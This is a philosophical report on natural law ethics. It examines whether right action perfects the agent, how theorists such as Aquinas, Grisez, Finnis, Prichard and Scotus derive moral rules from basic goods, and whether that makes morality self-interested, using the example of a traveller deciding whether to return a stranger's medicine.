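# Natural law ethics: whether right action perfects the agent, and whether community and other basic goods can ground moral obligation

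## What do natural law theorists mean by the good, the right and the agent's perfection?

Natural law ethics is a family of moral theories that base the principles of right action on what is good for human beings, given their nature. Its defenders hold that people can know these goods by reason. Many also hold that acting rightly perfects the person who acts and that acting wrongly damages that person. This report calls that claim the perfection thesis. "Perfection" here means the full development of a being according to its nature, rather than flawlessness, and is also called "flourishing".

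Angier, in *The Cambridge Companion to Natural Law Ethics*, traces the tradition to two ancient sources. Greek and Roman philosophers argued that certain ends fulfil human beings by nature, while the scriptures of ancient Israel set out commandments from a God who stands above nature. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, joined the two, and most later natural law theorists define their positions in relation to his. They now fall roughly into two schools. Classical natural law theorists start from a study of human nature. New natural law theory, developed by the theologian Germain Grisez and the philosophers John Finnis and Joseph Boyle, starts from goods that anyone deciding what to do can recognise as worth pursuing.

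### Aquinas on the good

Aquinas's account of goodness covers far more than ethics. In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), he argues that to call a thing good is to call it in some way desirable. A thing is desirable so far as it is perfect, since "all desire their own perfection", and it is perfect so far as it is actual, meaning so far as it has realised its potential. For Aquinas, goodness and being are therefore the same in reality and differ only in idea. On this view, everything that exists is good to some degree, but Aquinas distinguishes this from being good in the full sense. A human being exists in the full sense just by being human, but is good in the full sense only on reaching the perfection that a human being ought to have. An eye that lacks sharpness is a bad eye, and a person who lacks a virtue is bad in the same way.

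In *Question Twenty-One* of his disputed questions on truth, Aquinas defines the good by its relation to other things. In the primary sense, the good is whatever can perfect another being as that being's end. What merely leads to such an end is good in a secondary sense, as medicine is good because it restores health, which perfects a human being. What perfects a being depends on its nature, so the good of an oak differs from the good of a dog, and both differ from ours.

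It is not obvious how to infer a being's good from its nature. Aristotle located that good in the excellent exercise of the functions distinctive of its kind, which for humans means reason. Pruss (2025), in *Aristotle on flourishing*, objects that cats and bears flourish mainly in feeding, growing and reproducing, as many other animals do. He proposes that a being's nature fixes an order of priority among its functions, distinctive or not. Angier reports a more worrying example from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who argues that the average wild rabbit has a miserable life, and that a creature's flourishing can therefore differ from its natural end. A natural law theorist needs a way to tell which facts about a species bear on its good.

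Aquinas explains what is good for human beings in *The Natural Law*, question 94 in the part of the *Summa* that deals with human action. He compares reasoning about what is true with reasoning about what to do. All theoretical reasoning depends on the principle that one may not affirm and deny the same thing at once. Practical reasoning starts from the fact that everyone who acts does so for some end they regard as good, so its first precept is that good ought to be done and pursued and evil avoided. This gives no guidance until we know which things are good, so Aquinas turns to three tiers of natural inclinations. Like everything that exists, human beings tend to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they tend to mate and bring up offspring. As rational beings, they also tend to seek the truth about God and to live in society. By reason we grasp the object of each inclination as a good,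 and more particular precepts follow, such as to avoid ignorance and not to offend the people one has to live with.

Grisez (1965), in *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, argues against the common view that the first precept is a moral command, "Do good and avoid evil", which each of us finds in conscience. Coyle (2017), in *Natural Law and Goodness in Thomistic Ethics*, points out that, on Grisez's interpretation, even very wicked people reason from the precept, since they too act for ends that they see as good. A man who robs a shop to pay for his daughter's schooling is pursuing a real good, so to call his act wrong we also need an account of the right.

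### The marks of a natural law theory

The philosopher Mark Murphy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) and revised it in 2025, treats Aquinas's theory as the model case and draws seven theses from it:

1. God gives the natural law.
2. The natural law has authority over all human beings by nature.
3. All human beings can know it by nature.
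4. The good is prior to the right.
5. Right action responds to the good without defect.
6. An action can be defective in a variety of ways.
7. General rules can express some of these ways.

The priority of the good means that a natural law theorist explains why an act is right or wrong by pointing to goods and to how the agent responds to them. Utilitarians also put the good first, but unlike Aquinas, they ask us to produce as much good as possible. Aquinas holds that a bad intention can make an act wrong whatever its consequences, and that killing the innocent is always wrong. Theorists disagree about how to derive such rules from the goods. The priority of the good also doesn't settle whose good explains why an act is right or wrong. One could explain the wrongness of murder entirely by what the victim loses, without mentioning the murderer's flourishing. So a theorist has to defend the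 perfection thesis separately.

Many philosophers whom Murphy counts as natural law theorists, or near enough, reject one of the seven conditions. Philippa Foot and Michael Moore leave God out of their theories. John Duns Scotus, Francisco Suárez and John Locke thought that human nature determines at least part of the law's content, but that only a divine command makes it binding. The Stoics seem to have put the right before the good. Thomas Hobbes meets all seven conditions, even though he took the good to be whatever people desire and based his laws of nature on self-preservation alone. A natural law theorist therefore need not hold that the good is what perfects a being, though Aquinas and most of the tradition do.

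### Lists of basic goods

*Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics* (Shea, 2022) defines a basic good as a fundamental constituent of human flourishing that does not reduce to any more fundamental good. Money is not a basic good, since people want it for what it buys, but friendship is one if it is worth having for itself. Theorists agree on much of the list of basic goods and disagree about the rest, as a comparison of Aquinas with three recent books shows: Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Murphy's *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* (2001) and Jonathan Crowe's *Natural Law and the Nature of Law* (2019).

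| Theorist | Basic goods | Place of community |
|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | Life, procreation, knowledge, society, reasonable conduct (possibly not a complete list) | Present as society, an object of our rational nature |
| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion | Part of friendship |
| Murphy | Life, knowledge, religion, happiness, inner peace, aesthetic experience, friendship and community, excellence in agency, excellence in work and play | Named, as one good with friendship |
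| Crowe | Life, health, pleasure, friendship, play, appreciation, understanding, meaning, reasonableness | No entry of its own; friendship comes nearest |

Community, meaning life with others in mutual good will and common action, is on all four lists only if friendship is defined broadly enough to include it. Shea deliberately defines friendship broadly, to include everything from close personal relationships to living in harmony with others. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) likewise calls Finnis's corresponding good "sociability". The choice of word matters for a theory of duty because most of the people we could help or harm are not our friends, and a good that covered only friends would give us no obvious reason to care about the others.

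Crowe's inclusion of pleasure is unusual. Oderberg, in *Estructura y contenido del bien*, argues against it because pleasure accompanies other activities and takes its worth from them. Pleasure in watching someone torture an animal is bad because its object is bad, whereas no truth is bad in itself, even if someone uses it badly. The two schools also disagree about whether the basic goods can be ranked. All natural law theorists deny that these goods share a common unit of measurement, according to Shea, but new natural law theorists also deny that any basic good is better than, worse than or equal to another. Classical theorists usually accept a hierarchy, with the goods of reason at the top.

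Murphy's encyclopedia entry distinguishes two accounts of how we know that these things are good. Derivationists study human nature and its capacities and infer what fulfils it. They need some principle to connect facts about our nature with claims about our good, and they have trouble explaining how people who have never done any metaphysics know that friendship is good. Inclinationists say that we already pursue life, knowledge and friendship, and that we can see directly that they are good by reflecting on this pursuit. A problem for them is that people pursue power and prestige just as persistently, yet neither is on the list. Murphy thinks each method may help to correct the other. That seems right to me in outline, but it leaves open which method to follow when they conflict.

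Either way, Aquinas treats an inclination as evidence that something is good, not as what makes it good. Crowe disagrees, according to a review of his book *Natural Law and the Nature of Law* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He holds that something is basically good if and because human beings are characteristically disposed to pursue it and judge it good. That makes pleasure a much more natural entry on his list of basic goods.

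### The lost medicine, and four readings of the perfection thesis

A traveller alone on a railway platform finds a bottle of medicine that a stranger has left on a bench. The label has an address on it. If she takes the bottle there, she will miss a concert, but if she leaves it, nobody will ever know she saw it.

The stranger's health is at stake, and so is the traveller's enjoyment of music, which falls under aesthetic experience on Finnis's list and Murphy's. Aquinas discusses a related duty in *The Natural Law*. One should give back what another person has entrusted to one's keeping, he says, though the rule has exceptions, for instance when the owner means to harm one's country. Our traveller has no such excuse. But nobody entrusted her with anything either, and she has made no promise. Suppose all the same that she ought to return the bottle. By the perfection thesis she then does better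 as a human being by missing the concert, and this could mean any of four things:

- Causal: returning the medicine brings about her flourishing.
- Constitutive: returning it is itself part of her flourishing.
- Explanatory: returning it is right because it perfects her.
- Motivational: she returns it for the sake of her own perfection.

Hobbes, for example, needs only the causal claim, since his laws of nature tell people how to stay alive. In the traveller's case most of the usual causes are missing. No one will thank her if she keeps her name to herself, or blame her if she goes to the concert. The remaining effect is on her own mind: a slightly worse habit, perhaps, or the remorse of conscience, which Aquinas regarded as the most immediate penalty for breaking the natural law. These effects are real, but they vary from person to person, and someone who has forgotten the bottle by the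 interval may lose very little.

On the constitutive claim, she loses something whether or not she feels it. Aquinas argues that a rational being is naturally inclined to act in accord with reason, as fire is inclined to give warmth, and that acting in accord with reason is acting virtuously. Coyle concludes that happiness, for Aquinas, consists mainly in virtuous activity, with bodily goods second, and he accuses Finnis of reversing this order by treating the virtues as mere ways of pursuing goods like life and knowledge. The charge is fair about emphasis but a little too strong, because Finnis counts practical reasonableness as a basic good, so a person who chooses well is already enjoying one of the goods on his list. Melissa Moschella, a philosopher in the new natural law school, argues similarly in Church Life Journal's *Human Flourishing, Morality, and God* that personal integrity gives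 us a reason to act morally that does not depend on how things turn out, so the traveller would have that reason even if the stranger turned out to own a second bottle.

The constitutive claim cannot explain why the traveller ought to return the medicine, though. If returning it perfects her because it is virtuous, and it is virtuous because it is right, then her perfection cannot be what makes it right. The explanatory claim requires a good that we can identify before we know what is right. New natural law theorists think the basic goods qualify, because to know that I must not harm my neighbour, I first have to know what is good for my neighbour. But the obvious good in this case is the stranger's health, which is not a perfection of the traveller. Moschella writes that the directives of practical reason get their moral force from their connection to "our flourishing", which could mean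 each agent's own flourishing or that of human beings together. Her standard of integral human fulfilment, the all-round flourishing of people in a harmonious community, suggests the second. On that interpretation, the traveller's own perfection is only part of what makes her act right.

The motivational claim is about what the traveller is aiming at. Aquinas says that all things desire their own perfection, but he says this of everything that exists, including things that have no motives, so it can hardly settle what a person has in mind. His premise in question 94, that whoever acts does so for an end that has the character of a good, is weaker still, because the good could be someone else's. In a 2019 post, Pruss considers the theory that we do everything in pursuit of our own flourishing, and he regards its denial as a serious option. He also observes that we flourish in large part by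 promoting the wellbeing of others, and that an intention can shape what we do without our thinking about it, as the aim of enjoyment does when we bite into a good sandwich. So even if the motivational claim is true, the traveller may be thinking only about the medicine, not her own perfection, as she walks to the stranger's door.

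## How do rules of right action follow from basic goods?

A list of basic goods isn't enough to determine which actions are right, since a man who robs a shop to pay for his daughter's schooling is also pursuing a basic good. To explain why he acts wrongly, a natural law theorist has to say what is defective about how he responds to the goods.

Everyone faces this problem, not only criminals. Grisez (1989), in *A Contemporary Natural-Law Ethics*, points out that we face a choice only when each option offers some good that the other lacks, so whatever we choose, we also had a reason to choose something else. According to Grisez and Finnis, the utilitarian instruction to produce as much good as possible doesn't help, because the goods have no common measure. Finnis, in *Basic Requirements of Practical Reasonableness*, a chapter of *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, compares following it to adding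 up the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murphy distinguishes three ways of getting from basic goods to right action. Some theorists start from a master rule and derive narrower rules from it. Others have no master rule, but test each proposed rule against what we know about the goods. A third group relies on the judgment of a practically wise person. Aquinas is hard to place. He tells us where to look for a defect in an act (in its object, end or circumstances, for example), but Murphy finds no obvious master rule in his work. Finnis later argued that Aquinas did have one, which is that we should love our neighbours as ourselves.

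### Grisez's first principle of morality

Grisez's master rule, stated in *Christian Moral Principles* (1983), is that when we act for human goods, we ought to choose only those possibilities "whose willing is compatible with a will toward integral human fulfillment". By integral human fulfilment he means the realisation of all the human goods in the whole human community, including the dead and people not yet born. No one could bring this about, and Grisez calls it an ideal rather than a goal. It regulates how we pursue life, friendship and the other goods we already have reason to pursue, but it isn't a further good that supplies new reasons for acting.

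Two students might give up music to study medicine. One still thinks music is worthwhile and is glad that other people play it, so she keeps what Grisez calls openness to the goods she did not choose. The other loses this openness by deciding that music was always a waste of time, and treats one good as if it were the whole of human fulfilment.

Nobody could deduce a rule about promises or adultery directly from anything so general. Grisez therefore puts eight intermediate principles between the master rule and specific rules, and calls them "modes of responsibility". In simplified form, the list in *Christian Moral Principles* is:

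1. Don't let laziness or low spirits keep you from acting for a good.
2. Don't go it alone, out of enthusiasm or impatience, when cooperation would let more people share in the good.
3. Don't satisfy a craving unless you thereby pursue some good besides the satisfaction.
4. Don't let fear or disgust put you off unless you are avoiding some evil besides the unpleasantness of the feeling.
5. Don't favour anyone, including yourself, because of your feelings about them, unless the goods themselves require it.
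6. Don't prefer the experience of a good to its fuller reality.
7. Don't destroy, damage or impede a good out of hostility.
8. Don't destroy, damage or impede one instance of a good because you want another instance more.

Each principle concerns a feeling that can move us to act, or stop us from acting, without giving us a reason. The fifth is roughly the Golden Rule, and the eighth is the old maxim that we may not do evil so that good may come of it.

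To reach a specific rule, Grisez combines one of these principles with a description of a kind of act. For example, if Jane wants her husband to be faithful but sleeps with another man, she makes an exception for herself, which the fifth principle rules out, so she acts wrongly. The description has to cover what the agent intends as well as what happens. Someone might reveal a man's shameful secret out of spite, to shock him into repentance, or because this is the only way to protect an innocent third party. The man loses his reputation in every case, but the person protecting someone else accepts that loss only as a side effect. Grisez does not apply the eighth principle to side effects, and he could hardly do so, since every choice leaves some good unserved. But he does apply the fifth to them, so students who party all night and then complain about noise during the day are being unfair,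 even though they don't aim to keep anyone awake.

Grisez can therefore explain why some moral rules have exceptions and others have none. If an act involves choosing to kill an innocent person, no further fact can make it right, even if a mob will otherwise kill that person and several others. But we may break a promise if keeping it would have such grave consequences that even the people to whom we made it would agree to our breaking it.

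Moschella keeps the master rule almost word for word in her 2025 book *Ethics, Politics, and Natural Law*, but in Church Life Journal she explains it in terms of membership, so that a choice is upright if it is compatible with belonging to an ideal community. She also proposes a "vocation principle", which Harms, in a review of the book, describes as a way of ordering the goods in one's life by giving priority to existing commitments. The version of the master rule in Tollefsen's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* is more demanding in one respect, because it requires us to contribute to the community's flourishing as well as to avoid intentionally detracting from it. Someone who stays at home when she could help others may not be willing anything incompatible with their flourishing, but she isn't contributing to it.

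*Christian Moral Principles* offers criteria for judging whether any version of this rule is true. It says a first principle of morality must guide our choices toward overall human fulfilment, give unity to a good life, and leave room for ways of living that might contribute to "a complete human community". Murphy objects that this assumes a great deal, and asks why we should suppose in advance that a proper response to the goods aims at a complete human community.

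Grisez admits that he can't deduce the principle from anything more basic, so he supports it indirectly, arguing that it bases morality on human goods without requiring us to measure them, gives content to the traditional phrase "right reason", and fits several familiar ideas about what is bad in wrongdoing. One of these ideas is a version of the perfection thesis, that people who choose wrongly mutilate themselves by denying that some part of themselves has any claim to satisfaction. These are real advantages, but someone who cares only about developing all sides of his own personality could claim most of them for his view too.

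In 1989 Grisez argued more directly that to choose badly is to treat the chosen good as more complete than we know it to be, and so to be partly at odds with reality. This seems a better place to start, because it appeals to facts about the goods. It counts against the medical student who now despises music, but less clearly against an egoist, who can agree that your health is as good for you as his is for him and still do nothing about yours. Unless community is itself a good that he has overlooked, it is hard to say which fact about the goods he has got wrong. So I don't think Grisez has fully answered Murphy's question.

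### Finnis's argument against destroying a good

In 1980 Finnis did without a master rule. He proposed a set of separate requirements of practical reasonableness, among them a coherent plan of life, impartiality between persons and respect for every basic good in every act. Murphy describes the test behind this approach as follows: we can justify a moral rule by showing that it excludes only choices that presuppose something false about the basic goods. Finnis's best-known use of it is an argument that we may never intend to destroy an instance of a basic good, such as a person's life. In Murphy's reconstruction, with the implicit steps filled in, it goes like this:

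1. Suppose that someone intends to destroy an instance of a basic good.
2. Either she has no further purpose, or she does it to bring about some other instance of a basic good.
3. If she has no further purpose, she treats the thing she destroys as valueless.
4. But every instance of a basic good has value, so her choice presupposes something false.
5. If she does it for the sake of another instance, her choice makes sense only if that instance is more valuable than the one she destroys.
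6. No instance of a basic good is more valuable than, less valuable than or equal in value to any other distinct instance.
7. So in this case too, her choice presupposes something false.
8. A choice that presupposes something false about the goods is a defective response to them, and therefore wrong.

Step 6 is the claim that the goods are incommensurable, in the strong sense over which new and classical natural law theorists disagree. The argument depends on this strong sense because we might be able to rank two goods even if we couldn't measure either. The claim must also hold within a single category of good, such as life. Otherwise, someone who killed one person to save two could correctly say that two lives are worth more than one.

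Finnis himself puts less weight on formal argument. He says in *Basic Requirements of Practical Reasonableness* that the rule is self-evident once we have given up weighing consequences, and that he means his remarks only to clarify it. He imagines a blackmailer who will spare his hostages if you kill an innocent man. The killing itself only ends a life. If the hostages survive, it will be because the blackmailer later decides to spare them, and you can't use that decision to redescribe your own act as a rescue.

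One can doubt step 5 even if one accepts step 6. Finnis lets his scholar choose her career even though she could have saved patients as a doctor, and he doesn't accuse her of thinking that knowledge is worth more than lives. Why, then, must someone who kills to save the hostages believe that their lives are worth more than the victim's? Finnis answers that the scholar damages the good of life only indirectly, through an act that directly promotes knowledge, while the killer chooses an act that in itself only damages that good. The distinction is plausible, but the argument now depends heavily on it, because incommensurability alone doesn't explain why the scholar may go ahead and the killer may not.

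### Are some goods plainly worth more than others?

Many philosophers reject step 6 outright, including some natural law theorists. Shea imagines someone who falls dangerously ill and has to choose between going to hospital and having dinner with a friend. He says that protecting her life surely matters more here than promoting her friendship. He claims only that some such comparisons are objectively true, not that life always comes first. Koons, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, compares the life of an innocent young person with some trivial bit of play. He argues that if Finnis can appeal to self-evidence, so can his critics, and it seems self-evident that the life is worth more.

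In *Sanctity of Life and Future of Value Arguments* (University at Buffalo, 2024), a discussion of Tollefsen's work, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar adds starker cases. In one, an angel must allow either one person to pinch another or a third person to torture and kill a fourth. Kershnar asks whether the angel really needs to toss a coin. In another, a man has one life-saving pill and can either divide it among twenty people or give all of it to one person who needs the whole dose. Kershnar asks whether we are unable to say which would be better.

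New natural law theorists can reply that they already allow some comparisons. Finnis says in *Basic Requirements of Practical Reasonableness* that it is reasonable to prefer life to property, since property is only a means, and to prefer a wound to a maiming when one or the other is inevitable. It is also reasonable to prefer an option that has everything good about its alternative and something more. They can add that some goods depend on others, which Koons reports they accept as a ground for ranking options. This considerably weakens Shea's example, because the patient will have no more dinners with anyone if she dies. But none of these replies resolves the cases of the angel and the man with the pill. Finnis compares greater and lesser harms to the same good in the same person, whereas the pinch and the killing befall different people. And saving the twenty does not have everything good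 about its alternative, because it does not include saving the one.

Another reply is that we can have good reason to prefer one option without thinking it more valuable. In the same University at Buffalo discussion, David Hershenov suggests on Tollefsen's behalf that Michael Jordan had reason to practise basketball instead of taking up poetry because basketball fitted the life he had chosen. Hershenov then wonders whether this reintroduces commensurability. Koons objects that people can revise their commitments, so a past commitment can't settle what to do now. This objection is too quick, because Finnis holds that we must not abandon our commitments lightly. But commitments rank options only for people who have made the relevant ones, and the angel need not have made any.

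Finnis also appeals to feelings. To follow the Golden Rule, I need to know which burdens I would find too great to accept from others, and he thinks I learn this from my feelings about goods and harms, not from reason. This could explain why the angel should allow the pinch, since anyone would rather suffer a pinch than be tortured to death. Koons replies that feelings matter because they are evidence of reasons. If my horror at torture is not a response to how bad torture is, it's unclear why it should guide me. He adds that feelings conflict, since what attracts me most now may not be what I would enjoy most or regret least.

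I find the critics more persuasive about the extreme cases. If some instances of basic goods are worth more than others, step 6 is false as it stands, and Finnis's argument doesn't establish a rule without exceptions. This objection doesn't require that we can rank every pair of goods, and Koons agrees that we can't.

The rule itself could still be correct. Koons also rejects consequentialism, but thinks better arguments against it include the separateness of persons and the importance of personal integrity. Murphy's 2001 book, *Natural Law and Practical Rationality*, rejects it on two grounds, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews: consequences often have incommensurable values, and they aren't all that matters in evaluating an action. Someone who accepts only the second ground can still refuse to sacrifice one person's life to save several others.

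Such a refusal can be very hard to accept. In Church Life Journal, Moschella imagines a case in which bombing civilians would probably shorten a just war and save many lives on both sides. She thinks a leader must still refuse. She denies that this would put the leader's integrity above the common good, because in her view integrity consists in respecting all the goods involved. She admits that such respect may seem intangible beside the number of lives at stake.

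The rule also has to cover goods less weighty than life. *A Critical Review of Natural Law and Practical Rationality* (2003) argues that Murphy still has to show that all nine of his basic goods, which include play, are inviolable. A father who stops his daughter's game so that she can sleep deliberately ends an instance of play for the sake of her health, and few people would say he does wrong.

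### The judgment of a wise person

Perhaps, then, we should trust good judgment more than principles. On what Murphy calls the virtue approach, people with practical wisdom show us which responses to the goods are defective. If they never lie, because they see that a lie would be a defective response to the good, we can infer a rule against lying. Murphy doesn't think defenders of a master rule or a method have any reason to reject this. They too need judgment to apply their rules, and Finnis acknowledges this need in hard cases, where it may be unclear whether someone is choosing directly against a good.

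Koons gives wisdom a larger role. He thinks it consists mainly in seeing which goods matter more in a particular situation. A courageous person knows which risks are worth taking, and a beneficent person knows whose needs are most pressing. He also claims that every precept of natural law has exceptions, apart from the most fundamental one, to seek good and avoid evil. By contrast, Aquinas held, on Murphy's reading, that killing the innocent and lying are always wrong.

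An obvious problem with this approach is that we need a way to tell who is wise. If we define wise people as those who respond well to the goods, we must already know what a good response is. Grisez concludes that virtues are "moral fruits, not moral principles". People acquire them by living up to good commitments, and principles make those commitments good. Harms, writing as a follower of Aquinas, thinks this has the order backwards. For Aquinas, she says, a virtue perfects human action according to the good of human nature, and without that connection we cannot determine what the virtues are. If she is right, studying human nature could help us recognise wise people without first giving us a complete set of rules. But we would have to learn a good deal from it about how to treat others, not just how to be healthy or clever.

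### Is it wrong to leave the medicine?

Suppose the traveller on the railway platform empties the stranger's bottle out of spite. Grisez and Finnis would both condemn her, and so would any wise person. It is less clear what they should say if she just leaves the bottle on the bench and goes to her concert. Any harm to the stranger's health would then be an unintended side effect, so she breaks neither Grisez's eighth principle nor Finnis's rule against destroying a good.

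Grisez holds that an act is morally required if omitting it would violate one of his principles. If the traveller can't be bothered to walk to the address, she violates the first, about laziness. But she wants to hear music, which is a real good, so the fifth principle, about favouring oneself, is more relevant. If she would be indignant at someone who found her own heart pills and went to a concert instead of returning them, she is favouring herself, and leaving the bottle is wrong, not merely less admirable than returning it. If she honestly expects no such help from strangers, she seems to pass the test. Grisez could insist that she may prefer herself only where the goods themselves require it, and nothing about music requires her to hear it tonight. But by that standard hardly anyone could go to a concert, since there is nearly always someone who needs our help more.

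New natural law theorists don't want a morality as demanding as that. Moschella says that Maximilian Kolbe, a priest imprisoned at Auschwitz who in 1941 volunteered to starve to death in place of a man he didn't know, had no moral obligation to do so. A defender of the master rule therefore needs to explain why the traveller might have to give up her concert when Kolbe did not have to give up his life. The natural explanation, that a life is a far greater loss than a concert, requires comparing instances of different basic goods, which new natural law theorists say reason can't do. They can appeal instead to feelings about which burdens are too great, but then the line between a duty and a heroic act depends on those feelings.

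We can use Finnis's method to judge some of the traveller's possible reasons. In *Basic Requirements of Practical Reasonableness* he says that my own well-being reasonably has the first claim on my efforts because I can help realise the goods only by taking part in them myself, not because my well-being is worth more than anyone else's. He also condemns indifference to people whom one could easily help. If the traveller leaves the bottle because she thinks a stranger's health doesn't count, she presupposes something false and acts wrongly. If she accepts that it counts fully but thinks she may put her own plans first tonight, it is harder to find a falsehood in her thinking, unless missing one concert is a small enough sacrifice for the help to count as easy. Finnis bases many of our duties on a further requirement, to favour the common good of one's communities, but that requirement would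 apply here only if she and the stranger belong to the same community.

A wise person would want to know whether the bottle holds heart pills or hay fever tablets, and whether the traveller could leave it with the station staff and still catch most of the concert. Koons notes that Aquinas thought we should meet our neighbours' extreme needs before their moderate ones, so if the stranger may die without the pills, a beneficent person will take them round. This seems to me the most sensible way to think about the case. Even so, the fact that a wise and good person would return the pills doesn't show that leaving them is wrong, because such people sometimes do more than they have to, as Kolbe did. We would also have to know whether such a person would think it wrong to leave them, and why.

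## If right action perfects the agent, is morality only self-interest?

Many people are suspicious of the perfection thesis when they apply it to someone like the traveller, who misses her concert to return a stranger's medicine. If every right act perfects the person who does it, morality can seem like an elaborate way of looking after oneself.

The suspicion covers two objections. The first is about motive. If she makes the trip in order to perfect herself, she is treating the stranger's illness as an opportunity for self-improvement, and most of us would think less of her. The second is about explanation. Even if she thinks only of the stranger, a theorist may hold that her act is right because it perfects her. That looks like the wrong reason, since surely the act is right because the stranger needs the medicine. This wrong-reason objection is harder to answer because it applies however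 good her motives are.

### The wrong motive and the wrong reason

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard pressed both objections. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he imagines someone who has always accepted the usual obligations but now finds them irksome. He would have to give something up to keep a promise, so he asks why he should keep it. Philosophers since Plato have often answered that keeping it will make him happier. Prichard compares this to making someone willing to take a medicine by telling him it will cure him. But the man wanted to know whether he ought to keep his promise, and even proof that keeping it would make him happier "only makes us want to keep" it.

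Prichard returned to the subject in his 1928 inaugural lecture, "Duty and Interest". According to Lesley Brown in *Glaucon's Challenge, Rational Egoism and Ordinary Morality* (2012), he thought that Plato and many later philosophers had assumed that a right action must be for the agent's good or advantage. He replied that anyone who ties duty to interest in this way has to accept that our only duty is to do what is to our advantage (*Moral Writings*, 2002).

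This sounds like an exaggeration, because it seems we could have many duties that each also happen to benefit us. A principle that Hurka (2010), in *Underivative Duty*, finds in Prichard's work may explain the claim. Prichard thought that a proper description of a duty must mention what grounds it. If we ought to do something because it has a certain feature, our duty is really to do an act with that feature. So if the traveller ought to return the medicine because this will perfect her, her duty is really to perfect herself, and returning the medicine is only how she fulfils that duty tonight.

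We can doubt that principle. A referee may have a duty to award a penalty because the rules require it, and the description of what he has to do still includes the penalty. But the wrong-reason objection doesn't depend on the principle. Hurka explains that a moral theory can go wrong by telling us to do the wrong things, or the right things for the wrong reasons, and Prichard usually complained about the reasons. He thought we ought to pay a debt because we incurred it, not because the money will make our creditor more comfortable. He objected to Kant in much the same way, saying that nobody could suppose that an act ought to be done because everyone could do it. Hurka adds an example from the Kant scholar Thomas Hill, who points out that we don't adequately explain what is wrong with slavery by saying that not everyone could live by a slave-owner's maxim. It would be even stranger to say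 that slavery is wrong because it stunts the slave-owner.

A footnote in Prichard's 1912 paper suggests another difficulty. If the badness of pain were the reason why we ought not to hurt other people, he says, it would equally be a reason not to hurt ourselves. Yet we call someone who wantonly hurts himself foolish, not wrong. A woman who lets her gift for music decay and a woman who leaves a sick man without his pills may both damage themselves. Natural law theorists can say that both also do wrong, since most of them believe in duties to oneself, and Prichard too thought we had an obligation to overcome our own timidity and greed. But the sick man has a complaint against the second woman that nobody has against the first, and the damage each woman does to herself can't explain that difference.

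Prichard's own view was that obligations have no deeper ground. Once we understand what an act would bring about and how we are related to the people involved, we see directly that we ought to do it. He says that the obligation not to hurt someone's feelings requires only that we are both human beings in the same world, which is about all that connects the traveller with the stranger. This leaves him with little to offer someone who doesn't see the obligation. Natural law theorists hope to offer more by pointing to the goods at stake.

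Still, Hurka gives an example that shows why Prichard's kind of conviction is hard to argue away. A man wants above all to be rich, and the most effective way is to kill his cousin for her inheritance. Most people are surer that he ought not to kill her than of any principle that we ought to do whatever satisfies our desires. No natural law theorist would defend that principle. But many people may be equally sure that the cousin's life matters whether or not killing her would harm him as a human being, and a theory of right action has to fit that conviction too.

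Prichard says that a man who pays his bills from fear of the county court has done what he ought, though he hasn't done it *as* he ought. By this standard, the traveller does the right thing even if she delivers the medicine purely to improve herself, so the motive objection is about her character, not her act. The objection still matters to anyone who holds the perfection thesis, because an act done from a self-absorbed motive is unlikely to perfect the person who does it.

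### Scotus on advantage and justice

John Duns Scotus, the Franciscan theologian who died in 1308, had a theory of motivation that allows for this worry. The philosopher John Hare explains in *Scotus on Morality and Nature* (2000) that Scotus took from Anselm the idea that the will has two basic inclinations, an affection for advantage (*affectio commodi*) and an affection for justice (*affectio justitiae*). Every act of will comes from one or the other. In *Divine Command*, Hare (2012) describes the affection for advantage as a drive towards the agent's own happiness and perfection, and the affection for justice as a drive towards what is good in itself, regardless of its relation to the agent. So even a high-minded desire for one's own perfection counts as a desire for advantage.

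Scotus sees nothing wrong with that desire, and thinks we will have both affections even in heaven. But we should rank justice first and pursue our own advantage only as far as justice permits. He considers a drastic test of this ranking, in which we might have to be willing for God's glory to prevail even if we lost our own salvation. The traveller faces a very mild version of the test. She may be glad that helping the stranger makes her a better person, so long as she would have helped him anyway.

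Anselm had also imagined an angel with only the affection for advantage. Such an angel could not help choosing as it did, and Scotus concludes that it would not be free. On his view, we are free because we can also care about something regardless of what it does for us.

Hare uses Scotus to argue against eudaimonism, the view that we do everything for the sake of happiness, even when we don't think of it that way. He counts Aquinas as a eudaimonist, because Aquinas says that our natural willing of happiness causes all our other willing, but he does not count Finnis as one. In *The Merits of Eudaimonism* (Hare, 2019) he traces the word to Kant, who used it for theories that recognise only one source of motivation and who thought that people living by them would be unacceptably self-regarding. Hare also says that obeying the moral law may well make us happy, but that it wouldn't be the moral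 law if happiness were the fundamental justification for obeying it. This point about explanation is very close to Prichard's. Hare goes on to defend a divine command theory, but one can accept that we have two basic inclinations without accepting that theory.

Aquinas's defenders can reply that he too believed in loving others for their own sake. According to Moral Apologetics' summary *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3, Section 3.3.3*, Jean Porter, a theologian in the natural law tradition, starts from the apparent conflict between Aquinas's claim that we all act for happiness and his claim that charity means loving God for God's sake and our neighbour for our neighbour's sake. One way to reconcile these claims is to say that a person's good is part of some wider good, such as the good of her city or of the natural world, so that in seeking the wider good she also seeks her own.

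If she would lose interest in the city once her own share disappeared, Kant's complaint looks justified. If she would still care about it, she seems to have the second source of motivation that Scotus described, whatever we call it. Moral Apologetics also reports a version in which her ultimate good is God, who is by nature self-transcending, so in reaching her end she comes to share a love that isn't directed at herself. This may make her motive unselfish, but it does so by making her happiness consist in caring about something other than her happiness. Scotus could agree with most of this, since he thought our final end was to become "co-lovers" with God.

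Scotus therefore gives good grounds for rejecting the idea that we must always aim at our own perfection, but not for rejecting the perfection thesis altogether. A will that ranks justice above advantage is in better order than one that doesn't, and that good order is presumably a perfection of the will. Hare reports that Scotus also thought that obeying the commandments suits our nature and leads us to our final end. So Scotus could agree that the traveller does better as a human being by returning the medicine, but he would deny that this should be her fundamental reason for returning it.

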